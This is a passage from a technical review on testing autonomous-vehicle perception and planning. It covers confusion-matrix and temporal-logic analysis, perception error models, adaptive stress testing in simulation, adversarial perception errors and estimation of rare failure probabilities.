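Frame scores also ignore an object's distance from the car, although closer objects are more critical. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes this problem in both average precision, the standard detection score, and a popular driving-specific version of it. Planner-centred scores address this by running the car's planner on the true objects and on the detected ones and comparing the results, so missing a car parked three streets away does not affect the score. But a comparison made on a recording does not show what would have happened next if the car had acted on the error. *EPSM* (2025), which weights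 errors in detecting objects and lanes by their likely severity, also warns that an offline score cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

### From a confusion matrix to a probability

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) calculates how a detector's errors affect the behaviour of the whole car. It starts from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the detector assigns each label to objects of each true class.

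Their example is a gridworld. A car drives along a road of 65 cells, and a sidewalk adjoins cell 57. On the sidewalk there is a pedestrian, some other object or nothing, and this stays the same throughout the run. At every step the detector outputs one of three labels, which the controller takes as the truth. After "empty" the car speeds up until it reaches its maximum speed, and after "object" it slows down to one cell per step. After "pedestrian" it follows a plan for stopping at cell 56. Its speed can change by only one unit per step. The car must meet three requirements:

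- If there is no pedestrian, it must not stop at cell 56.
- If there is a pedestrian, it must stop at cell 56.
- It must not stop at any earlier cell.

Badithela and her co-authors write these in linear temporal logic, in which the symbol □ means "at every moment". With $x_e$ for what is on the sidewalk, $x_c$ for the car's cell and $v_c$ for its speed, the first requirement is

$$\varphi_1 = \square\big(x_e = \text{ped} \;\vee\; \neg(x_c = C_{56} \wedge v_c = 0)\big),$$

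or in words, at every moment either there is a pedestrian or the car is not standing in cell 56.

The next step turns labels into movements. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be two states of the car and its surroundings, and let $O(s_1, s_2)$ be the set of labels that make the controller take the car from $s_1$ to $s_2$. If $C(y, x_e)$ is the probability of label $y$ when the truth is $x_e$, then

$$\Pr(s_1, s_2) = \sum_{y \in O(s_1, s_2)} C(y, x_e).$$

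Repeating this for every pair of states gives a Markov chain, a model in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. A probabilistic model checker then computes the probability that a run satisfies the formula. The calculation resembles the one for the three-cell world, but it works for any requirement that can be written in temporal logic, and the observation probabilities come from a table that most developers already have.

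Badithela and colleagues chose this matrix for one set of calculations:

| Detector's label | Truth: pedestrian | Truth: object | Truth: empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Empty | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

Suppose a pedestrian is present and the car starts at its maximum speed of ten cells per step. To stop at cell 56, it has to lose one unit of speed at every step. The labels "pedestrian" and "object" both slow it down, so it drops from ten to nine with probability 10/15 + 2/15 = 12/15. With probability 3/15 the label is "empty", the car keeps its speed and it can no longer stop in time. It needs nine such reductions and then the label "pedestrian" at the last step:

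$$\left(\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^9 \times \tfrac{10}{15} \approx 0.089.$$

This car stops as required in fewer than one run in ten (the paper prints the probability as 0.895, which is ten times too high), although its detector labels pedestrians correctly two times out of three. If its maximum speed were one cell per step, it could stop within a single step and would need only one correct reading, which has probability 0.67. Confusing a pedestrian with an object is harmless in the first nine steps but fatal in the tenth, and an accuracy score cannot show that difference.

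When there is no pedestrian, the effect of speed reverses. A slow car takes more readings on its way and can stop within fewer steps, so a few false "pedestrian" labels are enough to make it stop unnecessarily.

### Why the highest recall is not always best

Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector reports as pedestrians, and precision is the share of its "pedestrian" labels that are correct. Lowering the threshold for reporting a pedestrian usually raises recall and lowers precision. Developers of safety-critical systems tend to favour recall. Badithela and colleagues varied both and found that higher recall made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian but also more likely to stop when there was none, and that no setting gave the best result on all the requirements.

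This does not settle which setting to choose. We can use their formula for building a matrix from precision and recall to compare a detector with recall 0.9 and precision 0.7 to one with recall 0.7 and precision 0.9. We assume that the car relies on a single reading and that a pedestrian is present on one approach in ten.

| Per 100 approaches | Recall 0.9, precision 0.7 | Recall 0.7, precision 0.9 |
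|---|---|---|
| Fails to stop for a pedestrian | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Stops for nothing | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Behaves as required | 81.6 | 93.5 |

The detector with lower recall meets the specification more often, but it fails to stop for three times as many pedestrians. Choosing it avoids about 14 needless stops but misses two more pedestrians, which makes sense only if hitting a pedestrian is less than seven times as bad as stopping for nothing. That trade would be unacceptable on a quiet street, but it could be acceptable on a motorway, where a needless stop can cause a fatal collision from behind. The probability of meeting the whole specification gives every violation the same weight, so a developer choosing a threshold has to calculate the probability of meeting each requirement separately and then weigh the requirements against each other.

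### When an average error rate misleads

A plain confusion matrix averages over every object in a test set, regardless of distance. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023) replaced it with two finer tables in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*. One has a separate matrix for each range of distances. The other replaces object classes with the facts the car's plan depends on, such as whether a pedestrian is present. They ran YOLOv3, a widely used image detector, on nuScenes, a public city driving dataset, and calculated how often a car with this detector would meet its requirements. The finer tables gave less pessimistic results than the plain matrix.

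The three-cell world shows why distance can have this effect. There the car misses the pedestrian with probability 0.1 at every distance and crashes in 0.305% of runs. Suppose instead that it misses 20% of pedestrians at three cells, 8% at two and 2% at one. The average is still 10%, but the failure probability falls to

$$0.24 \times 0.126 \times 0.069 \approx 0.0021.$$

Each of the three factors is the chance of advancing at one step, because of a miss or a brake failure. Averaging over the steps of a run makes the factors equal without changing their sum, and a product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are all equal. Averaging therefore overstates the danger in this world. Splitting the data by distance gives a less pessimistic result, but not necessarily a more accurate one, because it leaves fewer objects for each estimate and does not correct another kind of averaging,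 which understates the danger.

The Markov chain treats the readings at successive steps as independent. Suppose that in 1% of runs low sun blinds the camera for the whole approach, so that the car misses the pedestrian every time and crashes. In the other 99%, nothing changes. The failure probability is then

$$0.99 \times 0.00305 + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 0.0130,$$

about 4.3 times the original value. The detector's average score hardly reveals the change, because its overall miss rate rises only from 10% to 10.9%. A tester who put 10.9% into the independent model would calculate a failure probability of 0.0036 and understate the true one by a factor of 3.6.

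Glare also changes which improvements are worth making. In the original world, halving the ordinary miss rate cut the failure probability by 70%. With glare, the same change cuts it by only 16%, because glare causes about three quarters of the crashes. Detecting pedestrians from twice as far away would give the car three more chances to stop. That would make crashes extremely rare in the original world, but with glare the failure probability could never fall below 1%. A second sensor that works in glare would help far more than a better camera detector.

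Testers can check recorded tracks for correlated errors by counting how often a miss is followed by another miss. If errors were independent, this rate would equal the overall miss rate of 10.9%. In the world with glare it is 18%, and a thousand recorded misses would usually be enough to show the difference. Three misses in a row are an even clearer sign, since they occur in 1.1% of approaches, compared with 0.13% if errors were independent. But the recordings have to include mornings with low sun, or the errors will look independent.

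The exact method can handle glare if the tester adds it to the state, as with the dark coat that a detector misses repeatedly. The chain then has one set of states with glare and one without. The tester also needs to know how often each condition occurs and how long it lasts, which a confusion matrix doesn't show.

### Perception error models

Running the real perception software in a simulator requires artificial camera images and lidar points that are realistic enough to provoke its real mistakes. A perception error model avoids this step. It takes the true positions from the simulator, adds errors and passes the result straight to the policy. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, write this as

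$$\text{PEM}(\mathcal{W}) = \mathcal{W} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{W}$ is the true state of the world and $\varepsilon$ is everything the perception software gets wrong.

To fit such a model, engineers drive with the perception software running and establish the true positions separately, for example by having people label the recordings. They match each detection to a real object and use the differences to estimate the chance of a detection under different conditions, the distribution of position errors, and how long a miss lasts. Suppose a car was in view for 1,000 seconds of the recordings, and the software lost it 400 times for a total of 100 seconds. In the 900 seconds it tracked the car, the software lost it at a rate of 400/900, or about 0.44 times per second. It found the car again at a rate of 400/100, or 4 times per second, so an average miss lasted a quarter of a second.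 These two rates define a Markov chain that produces misses in bursts, which the independent model cannot do.

Simulating with an error model takes much less computation, because the computer renders no images and runs no neural network for perception. Yan and colleagues report that earlier researchers used such models to estimate failure probabilities for automatic emergency braking, and questioned whether photorealistic simulation is necessary if the model reproduces the key features and distribution of the errors. An error model also lets testers control the errors directly, so they can search for the most harmful sequences, or sample rare errors more often than they occur and correct for this oversampling afterwards.

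The truck study of Warner and colleagues drew a new position error at every time step. If each error has a standard deviation of 2 metres, the average of ten has a standard deviation of only about 0.6 metres, so the errors have little effect on a policy that smooths its input. But smoothing cannot remove the error from a misaligned sensor that shifts every reading by 2 metres. If the recordings do not distinguish these two kinds of error, the model will make the misaligned sensor look as harmless as one whose errors average out.

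Recordings also cover only situations that arose on the recorded drives. If a new policy follows other cars more closely than the old one, large vehicles will fill the camera's view more often, and the error rates measured on the old drives may no longer hold. An error that never occurred during data collection, such as the detector consistently failing to recognise a person in a costume, has probability zero in a model that estimates probabilities by counting past errors. Conformal prediction replaces an assumed error distribution with a bound calculated from measured errors, but it also requires future data to resemble past data.

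### A controller designed for missed detections

Yan and his co-authors used their error model to analyse a controller mathematically before simulating it. The controller is designed to keep a car five metres behind the one ahead. Perception switches between a normal mode, in which it reports the gap and the relative speed with small errors, and a missed mode, in which the gap is unavailable and the relative speed is noisier. A Markov chain governs the switching.

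The difficulty is that the car cannot correct its distance during a miss. It can only make up for this once detection returns. The analysis defines a measure of error for each mode, $V = x^{T} P(i)\, x$, where $x$ contains the errors in gap and speed and $P(i)$ is a matrix of weights for mode $i$. The controller is stable if weights exist such that

$$A_{cl}(i)^{T} P(i) + P(i) A_{cl}(i) + \sum_{j} q_{ij} P(j) < 0 \quad \text{for every mode } i.$$

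Here $A_{cl}(i)$ describes how the errors evolve under the controller in mode $i$, and $q_{ij}$ is the rate of switching from mode $i$ to mode $j$. The condition ensures that, apart from the effect of sensor noise, the measure shrinks on average, accounting for switches between modes. A computer can search for suitable weights and controller settings together. For the car studied, the search found a controller that ignores the gap during a miss and responds more strongly to relative speed (a factor of 2.52, against 1.76 in normal mode).

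Yan and colleagues compared the new controller with three common kinds: a standard car-following model, a set of rules and a learned policy. Each ran 500 times. In the first two settings, a miss began once every 2.25 seconds on average and lasted a quarter of a second, so detection failed 11% of the time. All four controllers coped with this when the car ahead kept a constant speed, but the car-following model and the rules did noticeably worse when its speed varied. In the third setting, detection failed 43% of the time, and only the new controller kept the gap stable. The other three lost control of it, and collisions occurred after about 4 and 7 seconds.

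The comparison favours the new controller in two ways. First, the controller's parameters depend on the mode, so it needs a signal when perception has missed the car ahead. Software can flag the loss of an object it was tracking, but not an object it never detected. Second, the model keeps supplying the relative speed during a miss. Yan and his co-authors justify this by saying that the car ahead moves at constant speed, but its speed varies in the second and third settings.

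The switching rates are also assumptions, since nobody measured them on a real detector. According to the paper, real rates change with weather, traffic and light, and its model leaves out constant bias. The mathematics bounds the average squared error, which is weaker than a bound on collisions. If the average squared error in the gap were 1 m², the car could still be five metres too close, and so touching the car ahead, up to 4% of the time.

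### Telling the policy how far to trust its perception

A learned policy, like a controller, might benefit from knowing when its perception has failed. Bühler, Gaidon and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Driving Through Ghosts* by training a policy to imitate an expert driver in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The expert knew the true positions of all objects, but the policy's input also included "ghosts", objects that did not exist. If ghosts looked as solid as real objects, the expert would appear to drive through obstacles, and the policy would learn from contradictory examples. The researchers therefore drew each object on a map of the surroundings with a brightness that matched its confidence score, so that the policy could learn to disregard faint objects.

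| Policy and input | Average speed | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested without ghosts | 4.2 | 0% |
| Trained without ghosts, tested with them, confidence ignored | 3.2 | 0% |
| Trained and tested with ghosts, confidence shown | 4.2 | 5% |

The policy that used confidence scores regained its full speed but had some collisions, while the slower policy that braked for ghost objects had none. Bühler and colleagues caution that the difference in collisions has little statistical significance. Their success rates in related tests come in steps of 2.5 percentage points, which suggests about 40 runs per setting, so a 5% collision rate would be two collisions. The experiment supports the claim that confidence scores prevent needless braking, but it gives no evidence that they make driving safer.

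Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, tested how missed objects affect a driving agent, also in CARLA. The agent had to drive 150 metres along a straight road behind two cars that braked periodically. It controlled only the accelerator and brake, and received a 4-by-25-pixel image of the road from above. They erased some or all of the other cars from this image for short periods. They trained one agent with correct images, one with erasures, and one with erasures and a signal identifying the missing cars. Each agent trained by reinforcement learning for two million steps.

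The agent that had trained on correct images finished 85% of its runs when the images stayed correct, and always crashed when a car ahead was invisible. The other two learned to be more careful. In 60 test runs with changing erasures, they compared as follows:

| | Not told of erasures | Told of erasures |
|---|---|---|
| Runs finished | 58% | 33% |
| Average length of a run (time steps) | 3,818 | 2,516 |
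| Average distance covered | 133 m | 116 m |
| Share of actions that were braking | 70% | 57% |
| Average gap to the car ahead | 38 m | 29 m |

Grabowsky and colleagues conclude that the informed agent adapts better to the situation and generally completes its task faster. In one run it did adapt: it moved closer when the signal indicated correct perception and fell back when a car ahead disappeared. But it finished far fewer runs than the uninformed agent. Even with correct images, it finished 60% of its runs, compared with 70% for the uninformed agent. A run can fail through a collision or by exceeding the limit of 7,500 steps. The informed agent's runs were much shorter on average, which suggests that many of its failures were collisions. The shorter average is poor evidence of speed because a crash also ends a run early.

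The reward helps explain why the information did not lead to caution. The agent earned between three and five points for each metre of progress and lost 50 for a collision, the equivalent of 10 to 17 metres, plus any points it could have earned afterwards. This encourages an agent to use the information to drive faster when the road seems clear. With a heavier penalty, it might have used the same information to keep a larger gap.

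Yet the informed agent also earned about 16% less reward than the uninformed one in the mixed test. Extra information cannot lower the best achievable reward, since an agent can always ignore it. The lower reward therefore reflects what this learning algorithm found in two million steps more than the value of the information. The experiment also compared only one selected agent of each kind, and another training run might have reversed the order. Repeating the training from many random starting points, with several collision penalties, would separate these explanations. The signal in this experiment was always correct, which no real estimate of perceptual uncertainty would be.

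## How do researchers search a simulator for failures?

In most of the experiments above, perception failed at random times. A tester can instead let an algorithm choose the disturbances. The algorithm runs the simulator, measures how close the run came to a failure, and uses the result to choose disturbances for the next run.

### Any failure at all

Falsification, the search for any failure, needs a way to tell which of two harmless runs was more dangerous. The tester defines a measure for this, such as the smallest distance between the car and a pedestrian. If the car missed the pedestrian by 3 metres in one run and by 0.4 metres in another, the algorithm makes small changes to the second run and tries again. For a specification in temporal logic, the usual measure is robustness, which is how far a run is from breaking the rule and is negative if the run breaks it. For the rule "at every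 moment, the distance is greater than 2 metres", the robustness is the smallest distance in the run minus 2.

In their survey, Corso, Moss and colleagues point out that robustness depends on the units. If a rule covers both distance and speed, switching from metres to centimetres can change which of the two the search focuses on. One remedy they describe is to score each variable separately and have a second algorithm choose which one to work on next. A search based on distance alone may also keep varying a harmless overtaking manoeuvre, because cars in the next lane routinely pass within a metre or two, and never try the pedestrian further ahead. Simulated annealing, an optimisation method that sometimes accepts a worse run and continues from there, is less likely to get stuck this way.

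Another method, the rapidly-exploring random tree, builds runs piece by piece. It picks a random traffic situation, finds the most similar one reached so far, and tries disturbances that lead from there towards the random one. The Stanford AI Lab describes how researchers used this method to find failures in an adaptive cruise control system. The failures required complex movements by the car ahead, which random sampling would rarely produce. But the method needs a measure of how similar two situations are and access to the simulator's internal state, which many simulators don't provide.

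Falsification can find implausible failures, and in traffic some failure is almost always possible. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) note in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that an oncoming car can swerve into the autonomous car's lane at the last moment.

### The most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most likely failure. Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. Let $x_t$ be the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ the state of the simulation, and $E$ the set of failure states. The problem is then

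$$\max_{x_1, \ldots, x_T} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in } E.$$

AST treats this as a Markov decision process in which the agent is an adversary. At each step, the adversary picks a disturbance, such as a pedestrian's acceleration together with an error in the car's measurement of the pedestrian's position. The simulator applies it, lets the driving policy react and moves everything forward by one step. It then returns the probability of the disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. In the formulation by Koren and colleagues, the adversary's reward is essentially

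$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if a failure has occurred,} \\ -\alpha - \beta d & \text{if the run ends without one,} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every other step,} \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the car and the pedestrian at the end of the run. A failure spares the adversary the large penalty $\alpha$, which has the same effect as a bonus. The term with $d$ helps early in training, when no run has ended in a collision yet, because it rewards the adversary for getting the pedestrian closer to the car. The logarithm is there because rewards add up over a run while probabilities multiply. Maximising the sum of the log-probabilities is the same as maximising the probability of the whole sequence.

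A ten-step example shows how much likelihood matters. At each step, a pedestrian keeps the same motion with probability 0.96 and stops, starts running, veers left, or veers right with probability 0.01 each.

| Sudden moves in ten steps | Probability of one such sequence | Sum of log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | −0.41 |
| One | 0.0069 | −4.97 |
| Three | 0.00000075 | −14.10 |

Suppose one crash needs a single sudden move and another needs three. The first is $0.96^2 / 0.01^2 = 9{,}216$ times as likely. Even if all 7,680 sequences with exactly three sudden moves ended in a crash, their total probability (0.58%) would still be lower than that of the one-move crash (0.69%). A falsification algorithm would stop at a three-move crash if it found that one first.

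The example also shows how to set $\alpha$. If the only possible crash needed three moves and $\alpha$ were 10, an adversary that did nothing would score −10.41, which is better than the −14.10 for the crash, so it would learn to do nothing. Here $\alpha$ must be at least 13.7 to prevent this. In the truck study, Warner and colleagues saw the trade-off in choosing $\alpha$ on a real driving system. When they lowered $\alpha$ from 10,000 to 500, the share of runs that ended in a collision fell from 96% to 45%, but the sensor errors in those runs were more probable.

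### Tree search or a neural network

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the adversary. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which stores the disturbances it has tried as a branching tree. At each point $s$ in a run, it chooses the disturbance $x$ with the largest value of

$$Q(s, x) + c \sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s, x)}}.$$

$Q(s,x)$ is the estimated total reward after choosing $x$ at $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to $s$, and $N(s,x)$ is the number of times the search chose $x$ there. The second term favours disturbances that the search has rarely tried. With $c = 1$ and 100 visits, it adds 1.07 for a disturbance tried four times and 0.30 for one tried fifty times. An acceleration can take infinitely many values, so the algorithm adds new branches slowly and keeps returning to the old ones.

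The tree can also store seeds, the numbers that start a simulator's random number generator, instead of the disturbances. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so a tester can search a simulator whose internal state is hidden, for example because its owner keeps it secret.

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the tree with a neural network. In a typical version, the network receives the relative position and speed of the car and pedestrian and outputs the mean of a normal distribution, from which the adversary draws its next disturbance. After each batch of runs, training adjusts the network to make disturbances that earned high rewards more likely. The network applies what it learns in one situation to similar ones, whereas a tree search has to explore each branch separately.

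### The crosswalk experiments

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) compared the two solvers on a car that approaches a crosswalk at 25 mph on an otherwise empty road. The car uses a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following another vehicle. The modified version treats the nearest pedestrian on the road as the vehicle ahead and ignores anyone still on the kerb. At every step, the adversary sets six numbers for each pedestrian: the acceleration in two directions, and the errors in the car's measurements of position and velocity. A filter smooths these measurements before the car uses them.

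Both solvers found collisions in all three scenarios. A reward closer to zero means a likelier failure.

| Scenario | Simulator steps: tree search | Simulator steps: deep RL | Reward: tree search | Reward: deep RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
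| Two pedestrians, from opposite sides | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

According to the paper, deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% of the steps that tree search did, but this is true only of the first and third scenarios. In the second, it needed 43%. The figures for tree search are also averages multiplied by 100, to represent the number of steps needed for confidence in the results. Without that multiplication, tree search found a collision in the second scenario after 18,500 steps, far fewer than deep reinforcement learning needed, and in the other two scenarios it needed only about 6 and 16 times as many steps. Deep reinforcement learning did find the likelier failure every time. Tree search earned lower rewards partly because it left tiny sensor errors at every step, and their penalties added up, but its rewards were still lower with those errors set to zero.

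In the second scenario, the pedestrian walks almost straight ahead, and the car hits them because it doesn't react until they step off the kerb. This is a real flaw in the driving policy, and it can be fixed by having the car look beyond the edge of the road. In the other two scenarios, a pedestrian turns towards the car, and Koren, Alsaif and colleagues blame the pedestrian. The adversary could also add sensor noise, but the most likely failures used hardly any.

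These failures may not be the most likely ones under the paper's own model of pedestrians. The reward used $-\ln(1 + M)$ instead of the log-probability, where $M$ is the Mahalanobis distance, roughly the size of a disturbance in standard deviations. Ten disturbances of one standard deviation each lower the reward by 6.9 in total, while a single disturbance of ten standard deviations lowers it by only 2.4, so the adversary earns a higher reward with the single large disturbance. But the log-probability of a normal distribution falls with $M^2/2$, which makes the large disturbance less likely than the ten small ones by a factor of more than $10^{19}$.

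Each of these searches starts from one fixed situation. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, varied five starting conditions: the pedestrian's position in two directions, the pedestrian's speed, and the car's distance and speed. Dividing each range in half gives 32 cells, and dividing it in three gives 243. Instead of running a separate search for each cell, they trained one network with a memory, which takes the starting conditions as an input. The most likely failure it found had a reward of −92, better than the −126 of the best failure found by separate searches from the centres of the 32 cells. The network's failure also began from a situation that none of those searches had tried.

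### Unavoidable and repeated crashes

Adaptive stress testing often returns collisions that no driver could have avoided, and it tends to return the same one repeatedly. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) changes the reward to address both problems.

To assign blame, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the mathematical driving rules mentioned earlier. The rules define a minimum safe distance; for example, a car at 11.1 m/s that can brake at 6.9 m/s² and reacts at once needs 9 metres to stop for a stationary pedestrian. When the car is closer than the minimum both along the road and across it, it has to respond properly, for instance by braking at 6.9 m/s² or harder. Under the new reward, a collision counts as a failure only if the car responded improperly for more than a set share of the run.

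The researchers drew 1,000 disturbance sequences from each trained adversary. With the ordinary reward, the car was blameless in the most common type of collision, such as when a pedestrian walks into its side as it drives past. With the new reward, the car had responded improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor noise kept it from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it, a failure that engineers can work on. Under the rules, though, the car's behavior counts as improper only once a collision is already imminent, so a car that drives too fast past a row of parked vans is blameless until someone steps out.

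The other change rewards a new failure for being different from those already found. The search compares the paths of the vehicles and pedestrians, and the reward grows with the average distance between them. Corso, Du and colleagues tested it with two cars and two pedestrians, and asked for 25 failures each time:

| What happened | Ordinary reward | Reward for difference |
|---|---|---|
| The lead car came too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
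| A pedestrian came too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| The second car came too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

The search now finds two types of failure that it had missed, but 15 of its 25 results are still the unhelpful type. The reward for difference doesn't depend on who was to blame, and Corso, Du and colleagues left combining the two changes for later work.

Whether a collision counts as unavoidable also depends on when it is assessed. Warner and colleagues called a truck collision unavoidable if preventing it would have taken more than 7 m/s² of braking. On average, the required braking passed that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, but the time to collision had dropped below 1.5 seconds about two seconds earlier. A truck that had started to brake at that earlier point might have avoided some of these crashes.

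Lee and colleagues describe another variant, differential stress testing, which runs two systems side by side and looks for disturbances that make one fail but not the other. They used it to compare ACAS X with the older system it was to replace. For a car, this would filter out most unavoidable collisions, because the old and new software would both have them. It would also suit software updates, where a developer wants to know what the new version does worse.

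These methods require a probability for every disturbance, which is sometimes unavailable. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, tested a learned highway policy by controlling the eight cars around it through commands such as "brake" and "change to the left lane". The joint probability of eight such decisions is hard to model because drivers react to each other. Instead, they had people label traffic situations as dangerous or not, trained a neural network on the labels, and rewarded the adversary for creating situations that the network rated as dangerous. In one of two tests, the median share of unsafe time steps in the failures was 32%, compared with 21% for a simple reward based on the distance to the car ahead. However, such a search no longer favours likely failures.

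### Perception errors that score well

An adversary can also change what the policy perceives without changing the traffic. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) looked for errors that make a planner crash even though the perception gets an excellent score on a standard detection metric. They tested two planners in five scenarios in the CARLA simulator, such as overtaking a parked car and turning left across oncoming traffic.

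The search begins by hiding one vehicle from the planner for the entire run. If this causes a crash, the search shortens the detection gap from both ends, halving the interval each time, until it has roughly the shortest gap that still causes one. It then randomly restores some of the missing detections and adds small errors in position and orientation, keeping each change if the planner still crashes and the detection score goes up.

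In the left turn, one missed detection out of 390 and position errors averaging 6 centimetres were enough to cause a crash. The detection score was 0.98 out of 1. In most of the crashes, the score was above the 99th percentile of what BEVFusion, a strong detector, achieved on real recordings. The score can stay this high because it averages over the whole run, while the search concentrates its errors in the few moments when the vehicles are close. In some cases, the search shifted a vehicle's reported position a little further in each frame, so the tracking software followed it in the wrong direction. The simplest scenario, following another car, was harder to attack. The search had to remove 148 of 475 detections, and the score fell to 0.81.

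Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues tuned the system until it had no collisions in 100 random runs of each scenario, with errors from a perception error model. By the rule of three, the failure probability in each scenario could still be up to 3%.

It is unclear how often such errors would occur on a road. The perception error model gave them a higher likelihood than at least 95% of ordinary detector output, but a high likelihood for one exact sequence does not make it common. For example, if 100 independent errors are drawn from a normal distribution, a sequence in which every error is half its usual size has a higher likelihood than practically any sequence drawn by chance, yet one like it will almost never be drawn. Estimating how often the errors would occur requires the total probability of all the sequences that cause a crash, which Sadeghi and colleagues say they cannot compute.

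They tested how fragile the crashes were by making small random changes to the errors. Far fewer runs then ended in failure, although the detection score hardly changed. The truck's failures depended less on the exact errors. Warner and colleagues extracted three typical noise patterns from 300 collisions that AST had found, and these patterns caused collisions in every scenario they tried. The truck's failures are more worrying for an engineer because real errors would be dangerous even if they only resembled one of these patterns. An isolated crash is still useful if it exposes a weakness in the planner, such as relying too heavily on the tracking software.

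### Generated scenarios

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 uses diffusion models, which are neural networks that learn to turn random noise step by step into samples that resemble their training data. Warner and colleagues used one in the truck study to generate sensor errors. They began with 500 random error sequences and trained the model on the 30% that brought the truck closest to the other vehicle. They then drew 500 new sequences from the model and repeated the process.

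In the final test, 95% of AST's 300 runs ended in a collision, compared with 3% for the diffusion model. Each collision cost about 2 cents of computing time with AST and 52 cents with the diffusion model. But the diffusion model's collisions were more varied and much more probable, with an average log-probability of −1,491 against −2,870. Each log-probability is summed only up to the collision, so the gap would partly reflect timing if the two methods' collisions happened at different times. Even so, AST is supposed to find the most likely failure, and here it found much less likely ones than the diffusion model did. Koren and colleagues had warned that AST can converge on a local optimum.

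Other researchers generate the traffic. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes DiffScene, which learns ordinary, safe traffic from recorded driving and then steers the generated scenes towards danger. CCDiff, also in the survey, steers only the few vehicles that matter to the event and leaves the rest passive, to keep the scene realistic. Models trained on recordings produce natural movement but are hard to direct. *AnchorDrive* (2026) addresses this by using a language model to play out the requested scenario and then a diffusion model to regenerate the vehicles' paths.

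Researchers can also search for dangerous starting positions. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) generates critical scenarios from the initial scene rather than from the model of how the other vehicles behave. If those vehicles then drive normally, a crash is harder to dismiss as the result of unrealistic driving. *Dynasto* (2026) combines both approaches, using reinforcement learning for the other vehicles' behaviour and an evolutionary search for the starting conditions.

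Unrealistic traffic can easily produce a high collision rate. *RiskFlow* (2026), which generates a scenario in one step instead of many, warns that high rates may come from excessive acceleration or from vehicles that leave the road. A program can check for both. The usual statistical test compares the speeds, accelerations and other features of generated traffic with those of recorded traffic. This requires suitable recordings, and *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) notes that CARLA has no expert demonstrations to compare with.

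Even with good recordings, the statistical test is weakest in the seconds before a collision, which matter most. If a vehicle drives normally for nine seconds and makes an impossible swerve in the tenth, 90% of its movement matches the recordings, so it may still pass a comparison of averages. Recordings also contain very few crashes, so they provide little evidence of how people move just before one. A tester should therefore examine those last seconds separately and check how probable the other vehicle's movement was, as AST does at every step.

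### When the search finds nothing

If an adversary completes 300 runs without causing a failure, the tester cannot use the rule of three to bound the failure probability. The rule would put that probability below 1% after 300 random runs without a failure, but here the adversary chose the disturbances and based each choice on earlier runs. The tester also cannot conclude that no failure exists, because tree search is certain to find the best solution only as the number of iterations grows without limit, and no one knows how many iterations a given driving system requires.

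The experiments above show that a search can easily miss failures. In Koren and Kochenderfer's study, separately trained networks found collisions from 30 of the 32 fixed starting points. Tree search found them from only 21, so it missed at least nine where a collision was possible. The algorithm's settings also matter. AST made the commercial truck crash in 96% of runs with a learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) of 0.0001 or 0.0003, but in only 3% with a rate of 0.001 or 0.00005. A tester who had tried only the second pair of rates might have thought the same truck, in the same scenario, was much harder to crash.

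A search also covers only the disturbances that the adversary controls. The adversary in the truck study could not hide a vehicle from the truck, so its runs would not show how the truck handles a missed detection, however many ended without a failure.

A search that finds no failures is better evidence of safety if the tester has shown that the search works. One way is to plant known faults in the driving policy, such as a braking command that comes half a second late, and run the same search with the same settings and number of runs. If the search finds none of the planted faults, finding none in the real system means very little. If it finds nearly all of them, the real system probably has no fault that is as easy to find. This test doesn't give a failure probability. To estimate one, the tester must know how probable each run was and correct for it.

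## How is the probability of a rare failure estimated?

To estimate the failure probability $P_{\text{fail}}$, written here as $P$, the tester has to draw disturbances at random from a known distribution. The obvious choice is the tester's model of the world, $p(x)$.

### Counting crashes

Plain Monte Carlo simulation draws $N$ runs from $p(x)$ and reports the share that fail. Each run counts as 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, so a single run has variance $P(1-P)$, and the average of $N$ independent runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{P(1-P)/N}$. Dividing by $P$ gives the relative error:

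$$\text{relative error} = \sqrt{\frac{1-P}{P\,N}}.$$

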